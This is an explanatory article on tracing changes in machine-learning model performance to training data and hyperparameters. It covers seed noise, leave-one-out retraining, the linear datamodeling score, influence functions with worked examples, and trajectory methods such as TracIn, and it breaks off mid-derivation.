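# Attributing changes in model performance to training data and hyperparameters

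## What does it mean to attribute a change in performance?

In machine learning, attribution is the task of tracing a trained model's behaviour back to the choices that produced it. A model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to fit a body of data. A *training example* is one item of that data, such as a labelled image or a document. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which governs how far the parameters move at each step, or the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. Developers judge the result by a *performance measure*, such as accuracy on a test set, which is data the model did not train on, or the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts an example and that training lowers.

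A fall in measured performance from one model to the next usually has several possible causes. Newly added documents may have done harm, the learning rate may have been set too high, or the drop may come from random variation between runs. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so developers want to know which it was. Most research on this problem concerns the training data. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) organises that research around the behaviour to be explained, the training items that might explain it, and the way of measuring influence between them.

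Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe training as a process of three steps: developers choose data, apply a learning algorithm to it, and measure the model that comes out. In their notation a list of weights, w, stands for the data, with one weight for each available example. A weight of 0 leaves the example out and a weight of 1 includes it in the ordinary way. The learning algorithm A, which includes all the hyperparameters, turns w into a model, and a measurement function φ turns the model into a single number. The whole process is then one function:

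f(w) = φ(A(w))

An attribution answers a counterfactual question about this function, namely what the measure would have been with other data, or with another setting, and everything else unchanged. Attributing a change to data means varying w with A fixed, and attributing it to a hyperparameter means varying A with w fixed. The answer depends on the alternative, so the alternative has to be stated. "The learning rate lowered the score by a point" means little until the speaker names the other learning rate. Likewise, deleting ten thousand web pages may well have a different effect from replacing them with ten thousand encyclopedia articles.

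Under this definition, a training example does not count as a cause just because it resembles the test example. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers often check an attribution method by looking at the training examples it ranks highest. It describes this check as subjective and unreliable, since two images can look alike without one having much effect on how the model handles the other. A training photograph may look almost identical to a test photograph and still have little effect, because hundreds of others teach the model the same thing.

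The direct way to answer the question is to retrain with the change made. This takes a lot of compute, and most methods in the field estimate the answer without retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from that work that researchers should define the quantity they want before they discuss how well a method approximates it. Otherwise, a fast method may accurately estimate a different quantity from the one its user wanted.

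### Which change, and is it real?

People ask for attributions in at least three situations. The simplest is a comparison of two finished runs that differ in one known respect. The second is a comparison of two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments of a single run. They differ because of the training between them, including the batches of examples used, their order and the learning rate at the time. Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next without any lasting change in the model. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a framework for evaluating language models, treats this fluctuation as a separate source of noise and averages over the last several checkpoints to reduce it. In the third situation, a team may compare two versions of a model that differ in data, settings and code, and a single comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

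Before attributing a change in performance, developers have to establish that the model changed at all. People also build and modify the measurement φ, so a fall in the score can come from changes to the test set or the evaluation code. Developers can check for this by scoring the old model again with the new test set and code. If its score falls too, training is at most part of the explanation.

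Such errors can be very large. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models. One benchmark's code cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning contained a line break, so the benchmark recorded empty answers. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before reading the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Errors can also inflate scores. *Position* (2026) reports a mismatch between two parts of an evaluation program, written in different programming languages, that silently recorded every failed script as a success.

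Not all of these differences are bugs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with one harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 55.4% with another. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) held the model, harness and tasks constant and varied only the computing resources available during the test. Scores differed by 6 points between the tightest and most generous setups, and the company advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the configurations are known to match.

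Scores vary even when the setup is identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks and found that the score from a single pass through the test varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which pass was selected. This variation comes from randomness in how a finished model answers. Averaging over repeated tests reduces it, but does not reduce variation from randomness in training.

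### Leave-one-out retraining and seed noise

The most literal form of data attribution is *leave-one-out retraining*. Researchers train a model on all the data, then remove one training example and retrain from scratch. The resulting difference in the performance measure is that example's leave-one-out effect. Measuring the effect of every example takes one additional run per example, which is 50,000 runs for the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs.

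The compute required is actually higher, because one run per example is not enough. Training starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Two runs with the same data and hyperparameters but different seeds produce different models. The resulting differences in performance are called *seed noise*.

Suppose that a team trains its old recipe three times and obtains accuracies of 81.0, 81.6 and 80.7. It then adds a new batch of documents, trains three more times, and obtains 80.1, 79.5 and 80.4. The mean falls by 1.1 points, from 81.1 to 80.0. If the team had trained each recipe only once, it might have measured a fall as small as 0.3 points (from 80.7 to 80.4) or as large as 2.1 (from 81.6 to 79.5). Even with three runs of each recipe, a standard 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 0.1 to 2.1 points, so the team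 can be fairly confident that accuracy fell but much less confident about how much.

The error bars usually reported with benchmark scores estimate how much a score would change with a different sample of test questions, and don't include variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing single runs of different training recipes, then repeated one recipe, changing only the seed. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the usual sampling error was about 3.4 points either way, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

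Seed noise can hide the effect of a single training example. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, used 150 training images of handwritten digits and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, sets small enough to test every pair of training and test images. They retrained with and without each training image from ten random starting points, kept the last five checkpoints of each run, and tested whether the image's effect on each test image differed from zero. The average p-value (the probability of so large an apparent effect if the true effect were nil) was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. When they fixed the starting point and varied only the order of the data, the values were 0.025 and 0.49, so random initialisation accounts for much of the noise with the digits but less of it with the photographs. Pairs with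 a consistent effect existed but were rare. The problem is presumably worse in a realistic training set, where each example is a far smaller share of the whole.

Researchers therefore average over many seeds. The *expected* leave-one-out effect is the difference between the mean result with the example and the mean result without it. Estimating it takes many training runs, even for a small language model and only 1,024 training sequences. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 sequences. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one sequence missing. Within each seed, the full and reduced runs shared the same initial parameters and data order, so that part of the noise would cancel in the comparison.

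### One model, or models on average

Seed noise sets a limit on what any attribution method can predict. Ilyas and Engstrom make this precise by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into two terms:

expected squared error = (prediction − mean outcome)² + variance of outcomes between seeds

The first term is the *reducible error*, which shrinks as the method improves and reaches zero when the method predicts the mean outcome exactly. The second term is the *irreducible error*, which is the same for every method. In the invented example, suppose that the new recipe's true mean is 80.0 and the variance between its runs is 0.21, as estimated from the three runs. A method that predicted 80.3 would have a reducible error of 0.3², or 0.09, and an expected squared error of 0.30. A perfect method would still have an expected squared error of 0.21, so it would typically miss the result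 of an individual run by almost half a point.

Ilyas and Engstrom call this remainder fundamentally unattributable to data. That is true of the luck of a particular run, but the size of the spread across runs can depend on the data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how removing an example shifts the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. In the paper's small artificial regression task, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models much more scattered. An attribution based only on means would rank this point low, although a developer who wanted repeatable results would care about it.

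The split also separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how new models trained with the same learning algorithm, but without these documents, would perform on average. The second is how one particular model would have performed if the documents had been missing from its training. A team deciding what to put into its next run needs the average, but a team investigating a fault in a model it has already released may well want the answer for that model.

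To attribute a change in a particular model, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other source of randomness. The outcome then varies only with the data weights, so the irreducible error is zero and exact prediction is possible in principle. Their MAGIC method takes this approach. They point out that averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds would give perfect average predictions, while the reverse does not hold. However, a single-model answer applies to only one seed, so an example that helped this model might have no effect on a model trained with another seed.

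### The linear datamodeling score

Since single effects are hard to observe, researchers mostly test attribution methods on larger removals. The usual measure is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), introduced by Park and colleagues. Researchers draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and train a model on each. The attribution method gives each training example a score, and the sum of the scores in a subset is the method's prediction for that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results, averaged over the test items. An LDS of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 is what chance would give.

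In an invented case, a method gives four training examples the scores A = 0.5, B = 0.3, C = 0.1 and D = −0.2. The tester retrains the model on each of four two-example subsets and measures its confidence in the right answer to one test question.

| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Predicted rank | Measured after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
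| B, D | 0.1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| C, D | −0.1 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |

The method has swapped the top two subsets. The squared differences in rank sum to 2, so the standard formula for rank correlation gives an LDS of 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Real evaluations need far more subsets; Park and colleagues say they require 100 to 500 trained models.

The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so a method whose scores were all ten times too large would still get 0.8 here. Because the predictions are sums, the LDS also does not test whether a method captures how examples act in combination. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different relations between subsets and results can share the same individual scores, in which case the LDS cannot distinguish them. Sums are also sensitive to outliers, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse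 Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) observes that one badly wrong score can spoil the prediction for every subset that contains the example.

Seed noise also affects the LDS, which is meant to compare predictions with the *expected* result for each subset, because testers can only average a few runs per subset, often five. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that the remaining noise pulls the measured score towards zero. For ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the measured value is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of seeds per subset and λ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The paper estimates λ at 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and at 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. With five seeds, a flawless method would score about 0.77 on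 the image task and above 0.96 on the language tasks.

An LDS of 0.5 can thus mean different things in different experiments. The size of the subsets also matters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) found that scores drop sharply when each subset lacks only a single example, because the effect being predicted is then barely distinguishable from noise. Vary and colleagues train on random halves of the data with varying seeds, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom remove between 1% and 20% and hold the randomness fixed, so their scores are not directly comparable.

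## How do influence functions estimate the effect of a training example?

An *influence function* estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The calculation needs only the finished model and its derivatives, so it avoids the many retraining runs needed to measure leave-one-out effects. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s for simple models and small datasets. Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

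The function f(w) maps the weights of the training examples to a performance measure. An influence function is the slope of f with respect to one example's weight.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over n training examples. At the minimum, the gradient of J (its slope with respect to each parameter) is zero.

Now give one training example, z, a little extra weight ε. Training then has to minimise J(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. The old parameters no longer do this, because the extra term has a gradient of its own, εg_z, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. The parameters must shift by some amount Δ until the gradient of J cancels the extra pull. Near the minimum, the gradient of J grows in proportion to the shift and is roughly HΔ. Here H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which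 describes how the loss curves. Setting the total gradient to zero gives the shift:

HΔ + εg_z ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g_z

It remains to turn the shift in parameters into a change in test loss. For a small shift, the loss on a test example changes by its own gradient, g_test, times the shift:

change in test loss ≈ −ε g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The raised T marks a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. In the ordinary average, z has a weight of 1/n, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. The two minus signs cancel:

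effect of removing z on test loss ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example was helpful. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight, which gives helpful examples negative scores, while *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives them positive scores. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) defines influence by adding weight but mistakenly omits the minus sign when discussing removal. One way to check the sign of a set of scores is to include a test example in the training data, since it should come out as helpful to itself.

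The training gradient g_z measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters and in which direction. An example the model already predicts well has a gradient near zero and little influence, while an outlier or a mislabelled example can have a large influence. The inverse Hessian determines how far the parameters move in response to that pull. They barely shift in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small move would make the model much worse on other examples, but they shift a long way where the loss is nearly flat. The test gradient g_test measures how much the test loss changes as the parameters shift.

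Koh and Liang use a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the inverse Hessian matters. When they left out the inverse Hessian, the formula scored every training image of a 7 as helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, and every 1 as harmful. The full formula correctly identified many of the 7s as harmful.

The test loss in the formula can be the average over a whole test set, so the same calculation can estimate each training example's effect on overall performance. It does not work directly for accuracy, which usually stays constant when the parameters change by a tiny amount because it only counts right and wrong answers. Researchers use the loss or a similar smooth measure instead, but a change in that measure does not always change the accuracy.

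Koh and Liang also used the method to trace errors to training examples. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training set. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. When Koh and Liang computed influence scores for a misclassified child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 input features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

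### A worked example: fitting a mean

Take an invented dataset of four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a model that predicts the same value θ for all of them. The loss on a number x is half the squared error, ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4. The gradient of the loss on the number 10 is θ − 10 = −6, and H, the second derivative of the average loss, is 1. Removing the 10 means ε = −1/4, so the estimated shift is

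Δ ≈ −(−1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives a mean of 2, which is a shift of −2.

The estimate is too small because removing the example removes its curvature as well as its gradient. The formula uses the curvature from all four numbers, but the three that remain provide only three-quarters of it. The exact shift in θ for any extra weight ε is 6ε/(1 + ε), while the influence function gives 6ε.

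| Change to the number 10 | ε | Estimated shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce its weight by a tenth | −0.025 | −0.15 | −0.154 |
| Halve its weight | −0.125 | −0.75 | −0.857 |
| Remove it | −0.25 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Add a second copy | +0.25 | +1.5 | +1.2 |

The estimate is good for small changes in an example's weight and gets worse for larger ones. It also treats the effects of adding and removing an example as equal and opposite, which they are not.

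Statisticians correct for the lost curvature by dividing the estimate by one minus the example's *leverage*. Here the leverage is the example's share of the total curvature, 1/4, so the corrected estimate is −1.5/0.75 = −2, which is the right answer. For the mean of a thousand numbers, the uncorrected estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

Estimating the change in test loss adds another approximation. If the test example is the number 1, removing the 10 lowers its loss by 4, from 4.5 to 0.5. The influence function multiplies the test gradient, 3, by the estimated shift in θ, 1.5, and predicts a fall of 4.5. It overestimates the fall in loss even though it underestimates the shift in θ, because it assumes the slope of the test loss stays constant, while the loss actually flattens out as θ approaches 1.

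### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the trained parameters sit at a minimum of the loss, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around them, and that the change in the training example's weight is small. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, can meet these conditions. When Koh and Liang trained one on handwritten digits and retrained it without each of the 500 most influential examples in turn, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

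Deep networks usually violate the conditions. Developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save compute or avoid overfitting, so the gradient of J is not zero. Many networks also have more parameters than training examples, so a wide range of parameter settings fits the data equally well. The loss is flat in directions that connect these settings, so the Hessian has no inverse. The loss may curve downwards in other directions, where the formula can give a shift of the wrong sign. Removing one document changes the weighting of a large corpus only slightly, but a retrained network may still settle on an altogether different solution.

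The Hessian's size is also a problem, because a network with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. With one billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, which take up about four million terabytes at four bytes each. The computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of p.

The formula requires only the product of the inverse and the test gradient, not the inverse itself. Koh and Liang approximate this product iteratively, then multiply the same result by the gradient of each training example. However, the approximation can take thousands of iterations, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and researchers have to repeat them for every new test measure.

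### Replacing the Hessian

Most current methods replace H with a matrix that is easier to handle, usually the *Gauss-Newton* matrix, G. G keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters, so it ignores the curvature of the network itself. The advantage is that G never has negative curvature for the usual loss functions.

G can still be flat in some directions, so researchers add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called *damping*. In a direction with curvature c, the formula then divides by c + λ instead of c. This makes little difference where the loss curves steeply, but it limits the response where the loss is nearly flat. Damping can change the scores considerably. In the worked example, where the curvature is 1, setting λ = 1 would halve the estimate from −1.5 to −0.75.

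With *EK-FAC*, inverting the damped matrix takes little computation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC builds on an older approximation, K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and ignores all interaction between layers. Within a layer, K-FAC describes the curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the output gradients. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of G would have 10¹² entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which recovers some of the accuracy that K-FAC loses. Sindlinger and colleagues, working with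 much smaller models, found no clear benefit from this correction and used plain K-FAC.

The 2023 study included only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron layers, which make up most of a language model, and held the attention layers fixed. Its estimates may therefore miss influence that passes through attention. However, treating layers separately lets researchers split an example's influence into a contribution from each layer.

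Once the curvature can be inverted efficiently, computing the training gradients takes the most compute. Doing so for every document in a pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as the pretraining itself. The 2023 study tried two ways to reduce this work. The first was to score only the 10,000 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the test text, which misses documents that affect the model through a more abstract similarity. The second was to compress the test gradients and process many of them together, so that each training gradient had to be computed only once. Storing the training gradients is hard because each has as many entries as the parameters under study. *LoRIF* identifies storing or recomputing them as a bottleneck when researchers have many questions about the same data.

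*Gradient projection* addresses this by compressing every gradient to a much shorter list of numbers. *TRAK*, the method that Park and colleagues introduced, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix. A mathematical result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees that such a projection approximately preserves dot products with high probability, and the influence formula consists largely of dot products. The method proceeds as follows:

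- It approximates the network as a linear function of its parameters, which reduces the problem to logistic regression with gradients as inputs.
- It projects the gradients and computes a small curvature matrix from them, which is easy to invert.
- It scores each training example with a simplified version of the standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. The score includes one minus the probability that the model gives the correct answer, so examples that the model has learned well count for little.
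- It averages the results over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero.

TRAK projects the gradient of the whole network at once, so its small matrix can retain some of the interaction between layers that EK-FAC drops. It discards the fine detail of each gradient and, like every method in this family, ignores the network's nonlinearity. It also omits the leverage correction, which Park and colleagues found had little effect on their estimates. TRAK averages over models to reduce seed noise, so its scores describe the average behavior of models trained this way rather than one particular model. The datamodels method fits its scores directly to the results of thousands of retraining runs. In tests on image and text classifiers, TRAK roughly matched the accuracy of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the compute.

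*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2025) introduces LoGra, which reduces the compute needed for the projection. The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of products of the layer's inputs and its output gradients. LoGra compresses the inputs and output gradients before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient. It keeps the influence formula but discards any part of the gradient outside the smaller space. Choe and colleagues report up to 6,500 times the throughput of more compute-intensive methods, and a fifth of the GPU memory, on a language model with 8 billion parameters and a dataset of one billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

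As Sindlinger and colleagues describe it, *TrackStar* also works with compressed gradients. It estimates the curvature from how the entries of these gradients vary together across both the training examples and the test queries, treating blocks of parameters separately. It then scales every gradient to the same length, so a few examples with very large gradients do not dominate the rankings. The resulting score measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction. This suits a search for relevant documents, but it discards the size of the effect, so the score no longer estimates how far the test loss would move.

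### What the damped estimate approximates

For several years, researchers judged these methods by how well they predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining, and early results for deep networks were poor. Basu and colleagues published the best-known set in 2020. In a very small network, where they could compute the exact Hessian, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15. They concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile.

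Some of the disagreement came from the retraining results. To save time, Basu and colleagues removed an example and continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch. On ImageNet, they found that continuing for the same period without removing any data changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, so the extra training could mask the effect of removing a single image.

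Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a different interpretation. They divided the discrepancy between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- The *warm-start gap* arises because the formula describes a small move away from the existing parameters, whereas retraining from scratch may lead somewhere else.
- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts like a penalty on moving away from those parameters.
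- The *non-convergence gap* appears when training stopped early, since some of the change after a removal then comes from training for longer.
- *Linearisation error* comes from extending a slope in a straight line, as in the worked example.
- *Solver error* comes from approximating the product with the inverse matrix.

In every type of neural network they tested, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the discrepancy. Bae and colleagues call these gaps and not errors because each reflects a difference in the question. They then defined the quantity that the damped estimate does approximate, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It is the set of parameters that minimises

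(average divergence from the trained model's outputs) − ε × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the trained parameters)

In other words, we push the finished model to do worse on one example while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their current values. For squared error, the divergence term is equivalent to replacing every training label with the model's own prediction, so the trained model is already at a minimum, even if its training stopped early. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for this quantity, meaning that it gives the exact slope at ε = 0.

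Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and with the PBRF for five networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Training continued from existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
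| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining test covered only 20 random examples, removed one at a time. Removing a random example usually has a tiny effect, so the low correlations with retraining may be partly due to noise. The influence estimates still agree strongly with the PBRF. EK-FAC tracks the PBRF about as well as the slower iterative method does, including on a language model with 810 million parameters, and both do better than a plain dot product of gradients.

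Whether this makes influence functions useful depends on the task. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, which do not require an exact prediction of retraining. A team deciding which documents to leave out of its next training run needs such a prediction, and agreement with the PBRF does not provide one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* acknowledges this limit. It checks its estimates only against the PBRF and says they will probably miss large reorganisations inside a network during training, because the PBRF describes only small changes around the finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the reformulation.

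### Adding up effects for a group

Developers more often want to know the effect of a group of examples, such as a newly added dataset or all the documents from one website. Influence functions estimate this by adding up the individual scores. The scores can be added because a first-order estimate treats the effect as linear in how much each example is weighted during training.

The sum of the individual estimates can be far from a group's true effect and still rank groups correctly. In the worked example, the estimated effects of removing the 3 and the 10 are +0.25 and −1.5, which add up to −1.25. Removing both moves the mean from 4 to 1.5, a shift of −2.5. The estimate is half the true value because half the data is removed, and the same is true for any other pair. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern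 in real datasets, where predicted and actual group effects correlated well even when the errors were large. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that this need not hold in general. In the worked example, the estimate is wrong by the same factor for every pair only because the model has a single parameter and every number contributes the same curvature. With many parameters, one group may contribute most of the curvature in some direction while another contributes almost none, so the sums understate their effects to different degrees. Bae and colleagues also found that linearisation error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data.

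Adding up the estimates for individual examples is especially unreliable when the examples are redundant. Suppose ten copies of a document teach a model a fact, which a single parameter θ stores. Each copy pulls θ towards 1 with a loss of ½(1 − θ)², and weight decay pulls it back towards 0 with a penalty of ½θ². Training settles at 10/11, or about 0.91. The estimated effect of removing one copy is only −0.008, since the other nine still teach the fact, and the ten estimates add up to −0.08. Removing all ten copies takes θ to 0, a change of −0.91, which is eleven times the sum. A developer who relied on the sum would wrongly conclude that the documents had little effect. Adding up exact leave-one-out effects would be almost as inaccurate here, because each is also the effect of removing one copy while the other nine remain.

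A sum of leave-one-out effects can also be too large. If a model needs two documents together to learn something, removing either one loses the whole benefit, so adding the two effects counts that benefit twice.

Attributing a change to a *property* of the data, such as its language or style, adds the risk of confusing that property with others that occur alongside it. For example, documents from a forum may have high scores because of their topic rather than their informal style. Sindlinger and colleagues reduce this risk by scoring each training example against two test sentences that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and taking the difference. Influence from the shared words should largely cancel. They also train a second model without any of the examples that have the property, to confirm that the first model learned it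 from them. In their experiments, the highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property, so adding up scores only for examples that have it can leave out part of what the model learned from.

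## How can an effect be traced through the training run?

*Trajectory-based attribution* estimates a training example's effect by tracking that effect through the recorded steps of training, so it can also be used to examine what changed between two checkpoints of the same run. Influence functions use only the finished model, so an example gets the same score whether training used it at the start or the end.

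The simplest training rule is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the learning rate, η. Suppose a model trains on the numbers from the earlier example, one at a time and once each. Its single parameter θ starts at 0 and η is 0.5, so every step moves θ halfway towards the current number. Training on 1, 2 and 3, in that order, leaves θ at 2.125. Adding the 10 at the end raises the result to 6.06, a shift of 3.94. Adding it at the start raises the result only to 2.75, a shift of 0.625, because the later steps undo most of its effect. With η at 0.1, the shifts would be 0.94 and 0.73, so the order would matter much less.

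The order of training stages also matters. Developers usually train a language model on general text and then fine-tune it on a smaller, specialised set. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* points out that influence functions cannot separate the two stages. Computing them on the combined data means assuming that the final parameters are optimal for both sets, although fine-tuning may have undone part of the earlier learning.

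An example's effect also depends on the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most large models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients, so an example continues to affect updates after the step that used it.

### TracIn: adding up the steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn. In its ideal form, TracIn adds up how much the loss on a test example falls each time training uses a given training example. If every batch holds one example, the scores of all the training examples sum exactly to the total fall in test loss. The same holds between any two checkpoints, so TracIn can attribute the whole of a change in performance to individual training examples.

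The table shows the invented run in which the 10 comes first. The test example is the number 4, and its loss is half the squared error.

| Number used | θ after the step | Test loss after the step | Fall in test loss at this step | Rise in final test loss if the step is skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 8 | | |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.125 | −0.625 | −0.28 |
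| 3 | 2.75 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The falls add up to 7.22, the whole drop from 8 to 0.78. However, they do not predict how leaving a number out would change the final loss. The loss fell by 7.5 at the step that used the 10, but skipping that step would have raised the final loss by only 0.98, since the other three steps would have moved θ towards 4 anyway. The step that used the 1 moved θ from one side of 4 to the other and left the loss unchanged, yet the final loss would have been 0.5 lower without it. The two figures agree only for the last step, because no later step can change its effect.

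The ideal form is impractical, since it requires the test examples to be known during training and cannot divide a step's effect among the members of a batch. TracIn therefore approximates each fall by a product of gradients, and uses only a few saved checkpoints instead of every step:

score of z ≈ sum over checkpoints of η × g_testᵀ g_z

Here g_test and g_z are the gradients at that checkpoint. A positive score means the training example lowered the test loss. The formula assumes that between checkpoints, training visits each example once and the learning rate stays constant. It is easy to apply because it doesn't require a Hessian.

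The gradient product is accurate when steps are small. Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in test loss at individual steps for a classifier of handwritten digits. In the invented run, where steps are very large, the product for the first step is 20 instead of 7.5. The choice of checkpoints also affects accuracy. Late checkpoints add little because the gradients have become small, and a single checkpoint from the middle of the digit run matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one.

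Garima and colleagues mainly tested whether TracIn could find wrong labels. They mislabelled 10% of CIFAR-10 and ranked the training images by each image's estimated effect on its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods were restricted to the network's last layer. This is evidence that TracIn finds unusual examples, but the experiment does not test how well its scores predict the results of retraining.

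They also argue that leave-one-out retraining is the wrong standard when the data contains copies, as in the earlier example of ten identical documents. TracIn gives each copy credit for the progress made at the steps that trained on it. In-Run Data Shapley, a data-valuation method, also divides up the progress of a single run.

### SGD-influence: following the effect to the end

Predicting what would happen without an example requires accounting for the later training steps. In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) compare the actual run with an imagined one that has the same starting parameters and batches but leaves out the gradient of one example, z. They call the resulting difference in parameters the *SGD-influence* of z.

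Suppose training uses z at step t, in a batch of B examples. Immediately afterwards, the two runs differ by (η/B)g_z. At the next step, the gradients of the two runs differ as well, because they are computed at different parameters. For a small difference δ, the gradients differ by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. The step subtracts η times this amount, so δ becomes

δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ

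where I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ unchanged. Every later step multiplies the difference by a factor of the same kind. At the end of a run of T steps,

parameters without z − actual parameters ≈ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) (η_t/B) g_z

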